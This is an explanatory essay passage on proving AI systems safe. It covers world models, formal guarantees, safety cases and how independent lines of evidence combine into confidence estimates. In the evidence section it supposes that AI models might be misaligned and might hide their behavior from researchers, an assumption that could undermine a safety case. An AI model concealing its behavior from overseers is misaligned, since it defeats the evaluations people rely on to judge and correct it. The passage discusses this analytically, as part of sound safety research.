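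A limiter on a heater's output can guarantee that it never exceeds 10 kilowatts. To conclude that the heater never starts a fire, a developer also needs a world model in which 10 kilowatts is safe. If the model assumes a large room and somebody puts the heater in a cupboard, it may start a fire even though the proof is still valid.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the world model should be cautious, covering more possibilities than will really occur. The heater's model could allow for spaces as small as a cupboard, which might force the limit down to one kilowatt. The guarantee would then be more trustworthy, but the heater would be less useful. For a system that deals with people all day, a model that includes everything they might do could rule out nearly every useful action.

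The two sides also often have different properties in mind. One example in this debate is a machine that makes DNA to order. Proving that it never makes anything harmful would require defining harm and modeling how any sequence might affect a human body, which critics reasonably regard as out of reach. Proving that it never makes a sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens is mostly a matter of proving something about a program, which seems much more attainable. However, that proof wouldn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list or tampering with the machine.

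Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to do much of the proving, and events have supported them. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2, during testing before its release, took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Proofs about networks themselves have advanced much less. For large image classifiers, they still cover only changes to single photographs.

Better proof-writing doesn't supply the specification or the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that "harm" and "causation" are hard to define formally, and they suggest using several definitions at once. The evidence for a world model also has to come from finitely many observations, so the gap between finite evidence and universal claims remains. The argument that this is still progress is convincing for the heater, because people have tested the laws of heat on countless objects, while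 nobody has comparable evidence about one newly trained network. It is much less convincing for a model of how millions of users will act on a chatbot's advice.

### Safety cases

Developers can combine testing and proof in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence can include random tests, attacks, proofs about particular components, monitoring and plans for responding to failures. Anthropic's August report has this structure. Dalrymple and colleagues also call for safety cases, but with numerical conclusions.

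Combining evidence can greatly reduce a bound. Suppose the company adds a second program that catches 99% of the classifier's failures. The bound of 0.0003 on last year's roads then falls to 0.000003. But the company probably measured the 99% on failures it had planted or already knew about. If snow causes errors in both programs, the second may catch none of the classifier's failures on snowy roads.

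Dalrymple and colleagues likewise multiply the failure rates of two redundant components, such as two kinds of sensor in a car, if the failures are independent. The separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did not fail independently.

Arguments in words have the same problem. Anthropic concludes that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an analysis of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behavior. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

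Confidence depends heavily on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose a model is initially as likely to be misaligned as not, and each line of evidence is five times as likely if it is not misaligned. Four independent lines then raise the odds that it is not misaligned to 5^4, or 625 to 1, which is 99.8% confidence. If all four depend on the same assumption, such as that models don't hide their behavior from researchers, they may count for little more than one line, and confidence is then about 83%. Anthropic's four lines are surely neither fully independent nor identical, so confidence in a case like this lies between those figures, and a reader of the safety case needs to know where in that range it falls.

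### Feasibility and acceptable risk

Both sides of this debate can accept that finite tests alone leave the universal claim open, and the critics can also accept the premises about opponents and catastrophic failures. If the critics are right that strong guarantees are unattainable, society has to either accept a risk that nobody can bound tightly or do without the system, because the lack of guarantees doesn't make testing good enough. Proponents can't show that guarantees are feasible by showing how much people need them.

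How feasible they are depends partly on engineering, and will differ between a heater, a DNA synthesizer and a chatbot. Theory has made bridges much safer without coming close to proving that no bridge will fall. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. But people could learn from those collapses because each one destroyed only one bridge.

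How much risk to accept is a question about values. Even if everybody agreed that a system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing an irreversible disaster, some people would release it for its medical benefits and others would refuse whatever the benefits. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should decide this by collective deliberation and set yearly limits on how often harms of each size may happen. A developer would then have to show that its system stays within those limits.

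A rating of "low" can't show that, because nobody can compare it with a numerical limit. Experts are still working out how to put a number on the risk. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared two leading approaches, drew on a workshop of 22 experts to ask what rigorous risk estimates for advanced AI should look like, and produced a list of open questions and research priorities. The company with the stop-sign classifier can give a defensible number for last year's roads. Until researchers answer more of those questions, a company with a frontier model has to defend a judgment about the risk of catastrophe instead.
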